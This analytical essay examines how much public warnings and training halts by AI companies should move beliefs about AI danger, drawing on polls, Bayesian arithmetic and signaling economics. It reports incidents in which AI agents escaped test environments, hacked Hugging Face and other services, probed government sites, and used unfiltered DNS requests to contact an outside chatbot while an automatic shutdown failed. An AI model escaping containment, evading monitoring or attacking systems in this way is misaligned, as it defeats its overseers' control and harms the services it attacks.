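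In April, Anthropic warned about the dangers of its model, and people disagreed about whether it gained by doing so. In June, it played down the dangers of a model it wanted to put back on sale. This time it clearly stood to gain, so its reassurance deserved less weight than the April warning, except where outsiders could check it.

The order also gives some support to people who think warnings are costly. Officials who hear that a class of models can break into critical software have a reason to restrict it, and the company that told them can lose its product overnight. However, Anthropic's statement doesn't show that the April warning led to the June order. The loss was also temporary. A successor, Fable 5.1, went on general sale on September 1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on mythos.one, a personal website.

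Anthropic had begun keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and it acknowledged that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers." People might take more notice of this self-imposed disadvantage than of lost sales in April, because it is harder to see how the company could profit from annoying its customers. But few members of the public are likely to have heard of the policy.

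### What pollsters have and haven't asked

No published survey or experiment seems to have tested what motives the public sees behind AI companies' warnings. In the closest poll, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults why AI companies encourage people to *use* AI. The poll ran from May 13 to 15, between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain power and to replace human workers, and smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier.

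We can't tell from these answers how people interpret a warning. Someone who thinks AI companies want power might see a warning as a bid to write the rules or as an admission that could put that power at risk. The answers are more informative about warnings of job losses. People who already believe that companies want to replace workers may hear such a warning as a statement of the companies' plans, and believe it without thinking the speaker brave.

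Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same warning, telling half that it had lost the company customers and the other half that it had attracted investors, and then asking how serious the risk was. In the invented example, the two groups would differ by 37 points if everyone were certain of what they had heard. The difference would probably be smaller among real people, since some would doubt the story about the company's finances and others, like the small investors, would ignore it.

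## What audiences now expect AI companies to say

No pollster seems to have asked people how likely they think an AI company is to warn of catastrophe, so any estimate of that expectation has to rely on what the companies have said, how many people noticed, and polls on related questions.

### Seven years of warnings

OpenAI gave one of the earliest warnings in February 2019. It had built GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed, and it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Hardly anyone outside the field had expectations that the warning could contradict, but people who followed the story to the end had a reason to discount the next one.

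In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Two months later, 70% of the 1,001 American voters YouGov polled agreed with the same sentence, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and in September he said there was a 25% chance of things going very badly. In November, OpenAI wrote that it considered the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, potentially catastrophic.

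The warnings came more often in 2026. Amodei published a long essay on AI's risks in January, and in April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. On July 27 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The next day, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked Washington to help create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Within days Amodei called on the top American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

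Some of these warnings reached many more people than others. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three resignation posts on X. Jan Leike's, when he left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, though he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Someone who had followed the whole record would expect Amodei to warn and would be startled if he stopped, but someone who first heard of Anthropic through Coxon might have no expectation of him.

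### Leaders who play the danger down

Some leaders could still surprise a well-informed audience. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued on the day of the employees' petition that giving everyone "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. The danger he described is that too few people will have powerful AI, so few listeners would expect him to call for holding it back.

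In the newspaper model, an unlikely warning like that would move people several times as far as one from Amodei. The July petition carried at least one unexpected signature, from Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Lichtenberg's article mentions Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist instead, whose support was easier to predict. (A scientist's signature doesn't commit his employer, of course.)

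Expectations also depend on what a warning is about. Altman has warned of catastrophe for years, but in 2026 he played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse," according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). A warning from him about mass unemployment would now surprise people more than one about extinction.

### Two ways surprise runs out

If another warning from Amodei doesn't change an audience's views, the audience may discount what he says because it has learned that he always warns, or it may already believe him.

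A hypothetical skeptic thinks an AI company would warn 95% of the time if the risk were high and 90% of the time if it were low. A hypothetical believer also thinks it would warn 95% of the time if the risk were high, but only 10% of the time if it were low, and is already nearly sure that the risk is high.

| | Skeptic | Believer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation that the company will warn | 91% | 91% |
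| Belief that the risk is high, beforehand | 20% | 95% |
| After the company warns | 21% | 99% |
| After the company says nothing | 11% | 51% |
| After a warning from a speaker who loses by it | 60% | 99% |

The last row uses the earlier example of a company that loses business by warning.

Pollsters who asked only about expectations would get the same answer from the skeptic and the believer. If they asked only about the risk, they would get different answers, but they couldn't tell whether the skeptic had discounted the warnings or never heard any. The most direct question is whether the company would have given the same warning if its tests had found nothing wrong. The skeptic would put the chance at 90% and the believer at 10%.

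Researchers could also change the speaker. A warning from someone with something to lose would triple the skeptic's belief and hardly affect the believer's. A missing warning lowers the believer's estimate by 44 points and the skeptic's by 9, because the believer relied on the company to speak up only when it had a reason to.

Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives should also persuade the skeptic more. The research firm Engagious came close to testing this with focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In late July 2026 the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August the firm replaced the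 three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's AI had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new version was much more persuasive. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

This looks more like discounting than saturation, since people who were already convinced would have learned little from the incident. But focus groups are small, and Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between rounds. It also didn't ask whether the conservatives had tired of the warnings or had never trusted the three men.

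A warning can also fail because of its subject, whoever gives it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. However, the test was about which messages might move people to act, and someone can believe a warning without acting on it.

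### What pollsters found

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, just after Amodei's call to slow down. The poll asked about AI leaders' warnings, whereas CBS had asked in May why companies promote AI. About half of Politico's respondents said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important.

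Far fewer people trust these leaders. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% did not have much and 45% had none. If respondents to the two polls hold similar views, at least 24% of adults have little or no trust in the leaders but believe they mean their warnings.

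Those people's views are consistent. Someone who distrusts a company expects it to hide its product's dangers, so a warning goes against that expectation and may be easier to believe than anything else the company says. Distrust should hurt the credibility of a reassurance much more than that of a warning. A person can also believe that executives are sincerely frightened of what they are building without wanting them to be the ones who build it.

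Trust is also low when surveys ask about companies in general. In Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. A Pew survey from April 2025 found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Public Citizen, a campaign group, includes the Pew survey in its roundup *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*.

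Estimates of how many people fear a catastrophe vary with the wording:

- 27% of 3,008 registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, in a poll from May 29 to June 3, 2026, that Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes.
- 63% told Politico that there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. That includes 20% who called the risk "significant" and 17% who said it was "almost certain."
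- 73% told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

These figures can't show how much fear grew between June and September, because a person can be concerned about something unlikely. They do suggest that most people could still come to think destruction more likely. Only the 17% who called it almost certain clearly have little room to do so. Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't always make it a priority. In Jain's poll, just 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list.

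None of this measures what people expect a company to say. In the 1960s, a smoker's wife might have been terrified of cigarettes and still expected tobacco companies to call them harmless. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast," but they too may differ in what they expect AI companies to say. Some may think so because of the companies' warnings, and others may assume that the companies deny there is any problem.

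None of these polls has measured how many people know about the warnings, either. The closest figure is for awareness of AI itself. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from June 16 to July 19 and found that 24% had heard little or nothing about it. The figure was 47% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month and 9% among heavy users. The share of adults who had never heard an AI company warn of catastrophe was probably larger than 24%, at least before September.

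### A lecture at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured how one warning affected people who had heard different amounts about the subject. Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On March 11, 2026, he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

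About 180 people attended. Before and after the event, 89 of them chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
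| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing at all.

All the groups gave similar estimates beforehand, so the experts hadn't started out more worried than everyone else. Unlike the believer, they could still have become more worried. Most likely they already knew the arguments and had taken them into account. The newcomers could predict Soares' conclusion from the title of his book, but his arguments could still persuade them because they hadn't heard them before.

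However, the 60% represents nine people, and only two experts changed their estimates. The audience had chosen to attend a lecture on this subject, and their median estimate was already in the 40–60% range before it began. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The answer ranges were also wide, so a slight change of mind could count as 20 points or not at all. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own lecture.

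The study can't show what would have happened if Amodei had given the same talk. Soares doesn't sell AI, so the audience had no reason to suspect him of advertising it. An executive would have faced that suspicion but might also have got more credit for seeming to speak against the company's interest.

### Officials, specialists and everyone else

Suppose 30% of an audience thinks there is a 90% chance that a company will warn, and the other 70% thinks there is a 30% chance. If everyone is equally unsure about the danger, the newspaper model gives multipliers of 0.20 for the first group and 1.16 for the second. The average across the whole audience is about 0.87, and the second group accounts for more than nine-tenths of it.

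A pollster who knew only the average expectation, 48%, would predict a multiplier of 0.83, which is close to the true average but badly wrong for both groups. If the company said nothing, the average would fall by about 0.87, but this time most of the change would come from the smaller group.

Several members of Congress reacted strongly to Coxon's post, even though Altman and Amodei had both testified to the Senate about AI's dangers in 2023, which should make officials resemble the first group. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who has loudly promoted beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of racing blindly to build "a death machine."

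Coxon had given up his job, which audiences can recognize as a personal sacrifice. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, then backed him and put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. But Leike and Sharma had given up jobs too. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more, because voters had turned against data centers earlier in 2026. He also cites research on *availability cascades*, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it.

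Politicians can also react to a warning without learning anything from it. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who seems to have already been convinced of the need for regulation, wrote that he hoped such warnings would help his colleagues see it. President Trump had also heard the warnings, but he continued to oppose slowing down because he feared losing ground to China.

Specialists are often less alarmed than the people who come to hear about the danger. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question much like the one at Harvard, and their median estimate was 5%. They may have discounted the warnings, or they may know technical reasons to worry less. The survey is too old to show what they think now.

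People who know more about AI tend to worry about it more. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025, that included 16 questions about what AI could already do. Among the highest scorers, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. For guidance on AI safety, the lowest scorers trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers, while about a quarter of the highest scorers trusted nobody.

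People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert had views closer to those of the lowest scorers. That is another reason to be careful with the ten self-described experts at Harvard.

### Do the warnings make AI unpopular?

In an August 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted on August 16, Amodei answered critics who blamed AI's unpopularity on people like him. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but said that warnings were not the main cause. He blamed a "crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of looking for new ways to cheat them. He didn't think cheerful advertising would help, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He wrote that actually curing cancer would help. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was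 that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises.

Amodei had an obvious interest in denying that his warnings had hurt the industry, but less in admitting that Anthropic had failed to deliver. Some of the evidence supports him. Gallup found that Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years after 2023, even though the extinction statement had just appeared. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people before and after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be chance. Opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. So people became more hostile to data centers, which could raise their electricity bills, but not clearly to AI in general. Engagious's focus groups also didn't believe many of the claims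 in an optimistic script about health, food and the economy.

The warnings may still have done harm. Many people may not have heard them by July, and trust might have risen faster without them. Public Citizen, writing before Amodei's post, said the companies had talked of catastrophe and lost jobs and released products with little care for the public, then tried to win people over. That order of events doesn't show that the warnings did harm.

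Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, replied that the warnings reassured engineers, safety researchers, corporate customers and investors, who would probably have trusted Anthropic anyway, and persuaded everyone else that the whole industry is dangerous. She compares this with airlines, which learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. One of Anthropic's television ads opened with a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones. Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. Gioino's comparison is plausible, but she doesn't cite any measurement of how people reacted to the ad.

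Even if Amodei is right about the distrust, it could make his warnings either more or less believable. People who suspect that companies are always trying to cheat them should expect AI companies to hide the danger, so a warning should surprise them. But the same suspicion makes it easy to believe that the warning is another attempt to cheat them.

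## What a halt adds to a warning

A company whose warnings people suspect can stop work, which is more expensive than warning again. The newspaper model gives a rough estimate of how much more an audience should learn from a halt than from a warning.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an audience thinks a company is 90% likely to warn about its next model and 5% likely to halt work on it. The multipliers are then 0.20 for the warning and 2.06 for the halt, so the warning raises the audience's estimate of the danger by 0.20ρ. A halt that follows the warning raises the estimate by about another 1.87ρ, more than nine times as much.

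If earlier halts have led the audience to expect one 40% of the time, the multiplier for a halt is only 0.97, and the halt adds about 0.77ρ. These are the total updates in the two cases, as multiples of ρ:

| What the company does | Halt was 5% likely | Halt was 40% likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns, and may or may not halt | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Warns and halts | +2.06 | +0.97 |
| Warns and carries on | +0.09 | −0.42 |
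| Does neither | −1.76 | −1.76 |

The third row shows a drawback of having halted before. When halts are rare, people who hear a warning and then see the company carry on hardly change their minds. When people expect a halt 40% of the time, they end up less worried than before the warning, because they assume the company would have halted if the evidence were worse.

The figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the same evidence drives both decisions, so that a halt is like a warning that requires stronger evidence. But a company might warn because of what AI could do in ten years and halt because of a security flaw in its own network. People who hear about that halt should worry more about the company's security, but not necessarily about AI. The second assumption is that the audience knows the company loses something by halting, since that loss is why a halt requires so much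 stronger evidence. An audience that thought the company lost no more by halting than by issuing a statement would expect it to halt whenever it warned, so the halt would add nothing to the warning.

Even a costly halt shows only that the company is sincere, not that it has judged the danger correctly. About half of the Americans in Politico's September poll already thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it. A halt could mainly show those people how bad the evidence was.

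### The August halt

OpenAI halted twice in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the second halt from September 20 to October 1. The first is harder to date because part of it was over before the public heard about it.

One trigger for the pause was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Then, on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the rating on September 1, explains that such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

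OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) cites both events as reasons for slowing down. The company had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new requirements.

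Outsiders could not easily tell how much the two-week pause cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but named no sum. It gave a figure only for its new monitoring system, which needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That expense will continue for as long as the monitoring does, so it may eventually exceed the cost of the pause, though it is much less newsworthy.

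Some people reacted much as the model predicts. In *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), a blogger wrote that everyone had grown used to companies warning about a model and delaying it by two weeks, which seemed more like showing off, but that this announcement "felt entirely different." Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns.

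Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the halt "a bit of a script flip," since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, and had argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might make one necessary. This gave people another explanation for the halt: OpenAI may have stopped because its own safeguards were poor rather than because the models had become too dangerous for anyone to train. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it could still be right.

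Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing models that act against their intended goals. He also thought that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. The head of safety systems and several others had already left. Someone who believes that OpenAI halted to keep its staff has reason to discount the halt somewhat, but not entirely. The researchers work with the models every day, so if they were threatening to leave over safety, that would itself be evidence of danger.

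### The September halt

*OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), from the French outlet Le Recul, recounts OpenAI's published timeline of an incident on September 20. An AI agent in a training run was supposed to look things up in a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had failed to filter requests to the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and the agent used that gap to exchange messages with a public chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person saw the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work as planned, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

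OpenAI first stopped only that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it later decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It announced this on September 25, so the wider halt lasted between six and eleven days. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and the service other companies use to access OpenAI's models kept running. OpenAI also said it would not restart the run in which the agent had escaped.

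Four days after the announcement, OpenAI published the safety documentation for a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it had also rated critical. Le Recul pointed out that this didn't contradict the halt, because OpenAI had stopped developing models, not releasing them. But someone who had read only that OpenAI had stopped might reasonably have concluded from the new model that the halt wasn't real.

OpenAI had also made a second halt less surprising. Earlier in September, it had promised to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop. Now it said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

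News readers could get different ideas of why OpenAI had stopped. Condon's headline linked the halt to agents' probing of government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. The evaluator Transluce added that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. Condon's readers might have thought the company was in trouble with the government. IANS linked the halt to the escape on September 20, which might have suggested instead that OpenAI had found a weakness in its own security.

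OpenAI considered the escape much less serious than some earlier incidents but important because it was the first since the repairs that followed the Hugging Face attack. That is some evidence that the halt was voluntary. Almost any company might have felt obliged to stop something after such a notorious attack. In September OpenAI stopped more of its work than it had after the attack, over a smaller incident, which suggests it was applying a stricter standard. The escape also showed that the repairs hadn't been enough, so the halt could give people more confidence in OpenAI's sincerity but less in its competence.

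The officials Condon quotes discussed the incidents, not the halt. The Department of Education had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected, and the Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had seen no nonpublic information. President Trump said the same week that the US would not be "putting on brakes," but he was talking about AI development in general.

In a later post, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the halt as a competitive sacrifice, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They also proposed thresholds that no developer should pass without showing that it has adequate safeguards, and argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to the rest. But by citing its own sacrifice in support of a rule for its rivals, OpenAI made it easier to suspect that the halt had been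 part of a plan.

The polls described earlier are little help in judging how the public reacted to these events. Public First conducted Politico's poll between the two halts, and Quinnipiac published its results during the second, but the questions were about warnings and trust in AI leaders. Measuring the effect of a halt would require asking similar samples the same question shortly before and after it, and finding out who had heard the news.

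### Forced, cheap and unexplained halts

In the first example, only alarming evidence could make the company halt. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that something unrelated to the evidence, such as political pressure, would make it halt. A warning followed by a halt then moves the audience by 0.82ρ instead of 2.06ρ. The halt adds 0.62ρ of that, a third of what it added before, because most halts that follow a warning would now have nothing to do with the evidence.

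In the extreme case, a government orders the halt. Anthropic switched off two models in June because of such an order, so nobody could infer from the shutdown that Anthropic thought the models dangerous. No government ordered OpenAI's halts, though Condon notes that lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down.

A halt after an incident is a less clear case. Readers could easily take a typical headline, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), to mean that the attack left OpenAI no choice. But an attack, unlike political pressure, is also evidence of danger. People who had read about the Hugging Face incident in July had presumably become more worried then, so in August they could learn from the halt only what OpenAI knew beyond the news reports. It knew a good deal more about Astra, which outsiders couldn't test and which had played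 no part in the attack. Stopping work because of Astra was therefore better evidence of what OpenAI privately believed than stopping work because of the Hugging Face incident.

A short or partial halt may not prove much, because a company that doesn't believe its own warning could do the same. *Promises, Promises* (1989), an economics paper, examines a similar problem with governments. Businesses and investors can't distinguish a government that wants economic reform from one that pretends to want it because foreign aid depends on it. The sincere government may have to go "overboard," reforming much further than it would if people believed it.

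An insincere AI company would pause for two weeks if it valued the good publicity more than two weeks of work. To look different, a sincere company might have to stop for longer than its safety work requires. OpenAI's two-week pause and its September halt add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and neither covered all of the company's work. A company that only wanted to look responsible might have accepted those interruptions, but it would have been less likely to leave its largest training run on hold with no announced end date, as OpenAI did in August.

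People also have to be able to tell a halt from an ordinary delay. Training runs fail and data centers open late, and a company with such problems has a reason to present them as caution. During OpenAI's two-week pause, outsiders would have noticed, at most, that work was slow. An explanation published afterwards is easier to doubt, because the company has had time to choose it.

OpenAI gave its reasons in September, while the halt was still in effect. Its account included the failed shutdown, which a company looking for an excuse would probably have left out. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the offline training environment the company had built and how it had used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. These disclosures make an ordinary delay a much less likely explanation for the halt, though they don't prove that the halt was necessary.

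### Whose halt would persuade people most

Richard Nixon built a record as an anticommunist in the 1950s and 1960s, then opened relations with communist China in the early 1970s. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) try to explain why "unlikely" politicians sometimes make such changes. Their other examples include Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister who gave up the Sinai peninsula for peace with Egypt, and Carlos Menem, whose party had opposed the free-market reforms he brought to Argentina.

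In their theory, politicians in office know more than voters about whether circumstances call for a policy. Voters see the proposal but can't be sure how much it reflects circumstances and how much it reflects the politician's own leanings. Augmentation applies here too. When a left-wing government proposes a right-wing policy, voters are more willing to believe the policy is needed because ideology is a poor explanation for the proposal.

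The economists' 1995 draft contains the mathematics. If we leave out the politician's wish to win votes, the policy that a party prefers is

x = c + ε + γ

Here c is the party's usual position, which everyone knows, and γ is how far circumstances should move any party from its usual position. The remaining term, ε, covers recent shifts inside the party that voters can't see. If ε and γ both follow bell curves centered on zero, a voter who sees only x should estimate that

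γ ≈ k(x − c), where k = σ_γ² / (σ_γ² + σ_ε²)

To apply this to AI companies, let x be the number of weeks a company holds a model back compared with the industry's usual schedule. Suppose a cautious company normally holds its models back by four weeks, a fast one normally releases them two weeks early, and both now hold a model back by five weeks. If k is one-half, people should attribute half a week of the cautious company's delay to the danger (half of 5 − 4) and three and a half weeks of the fast company's (half of 5 + 2).

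By this reasoning, a halt is far more persuasive from a company known for speed. A halt by Meta might surprise people most, since Mark Zuckerberg has argued for giving everyone superintelligence. OpenAI falls between Meta and Anthropic because it has a reputation for moving faster than Anthropic but has also issued warnings for years.

However, k is smaller when people think a company's internal politics are unsettled. If Freedman was right about the researchers, part of OpenAI's change in August came from ε, and people who knew about the departures should have learned less from it about the danger. People may also assume that a fast-moving company had to stop because it had been careless, which was not a problem for Nixon. Anthropic more or less suggested this about OpenAI.

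Two of the economists' conditions also fit AI companies badly. In the draft, an unlikely politician has the advantage when the change is large and rare, and when it needs the public's approval. According to a 1997 version of the paper, such reversals are rare because they tend to follow extreme and unusual circumstances. But OpenAI halted twice within three months. A company doesn't need voters' approval to halt, although it may need to persuade its board and investors, who could react much as voters would.

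The draft predicts that right-wing parties will more often carry out moderate right-wing policies, but left-wing parties will more often carry out extreme right-wing policies. If this applied to companies, cautious ones would make most of the small halts, while a fast one would find it easier to win support for a drastic halt. Anthropic made a small halt. 北京商报 reported that the company had paused nonessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its models got out of test environments run by an outside partner.

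A reputation for caution helps instead when a company decides to carry on. If people expect Anthropic to stop at the first sign of danger, its statement in August that it didn't need to pause should have reassured them more than the same statement from a faster company. But Anthropic also stood to gain financially by carrying on, which made the reassurance less believable. We can't tell from the theory whether its reputation or its finances mattered more to any particular listener.

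No company's halt can persuade everyone. In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) distinguish disputes about information, where everyone might agree if they knew the facts, from disputes about values. A politician expected to oppose a policy can help with the first kind by showing that the facts favor it. But an official who accepts that AI is dangerous but cares more about staying ahead of China won't support a slowdown just because a company unexpectedly halted.

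### Halts promised in advance

OpenAI had promised part of the August halt in advance. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra because the framework required it to. Altman made the same point eleven days later, writing that "we always said we would take action" if the models' abilities outpaced safety. Anthropic's own rules, by contrast, hadn't required it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

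People who fully trusted OpenAI's promise should have changed their view of the danger on August 7, when they heard that Astra might be critical. The later halt gave them no reason to change it again, because they could already predict it, just as they could predict that a company will obey a court.

People who doubted the promise could learn from a halt that OpenAI keeps its word. Suppose someone thinks a company is 50% likely to be reliable, and that a reliable company would keep its promise to halt 90% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time. If the company halts, the chance that it is reliable rises to 82%. The chance that it will halt next time rises from 55% to 77%, so the next halt will be less surprising. But if the company breaks its promise next time, the chance that it is reliable falls to 36%, below the original 50%.

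How much a kept promise proves also depends on how hard it was to keep. Masson and Drazen (1994) make this point about governments in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*. Whether a government carries out a tough policy depends partly on the state of the economy, though economists had tended to treat a tough policy as a sign of a tough government. A government may keep its exchange rate fixed in good times and devalue in bad ones. Likewise, an AI company can halt more easily when it has a comfortable lead than when a rival is about to overtake it, so a halt while it is ahead is only weak evidence that it would halt under pressure.

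A promised halt is less persuasive because people expect it, but they learn more on average from finding out whether the company halts. If they think a halt is 5% likely, finding out moves their estimate of the danger by an average of 0.21ρ, up or down. If they think it is 40% likely, the average is 0.77ρ. They also learn more from the many occasions when the company could have halted and didn't. A company that wants a single dramatic halt to convince people should not promise it, but one that wants people to be able to rely on its decisions over several years probably should.

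This works only if the rule binds the company. Under OpenAI's framework, a staff group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can reject the advice, though a board committee oversees those leaders. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were catching up with dangers that had been theoretical when most of it was written. That is a good reason to revise a rule, but if OpenAI doesn't halt over some future model, people will have to find out whether that model was safer than Astra or the rule had changed.

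On September 28, during the second halt, OpenAI proposed a stricter arrangement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Stopping would then be the default, so a halt would surprise no one. People would have to judge the company by the evidence it gave for restarting, and they could do that only if someone outside the company could check that evidence.
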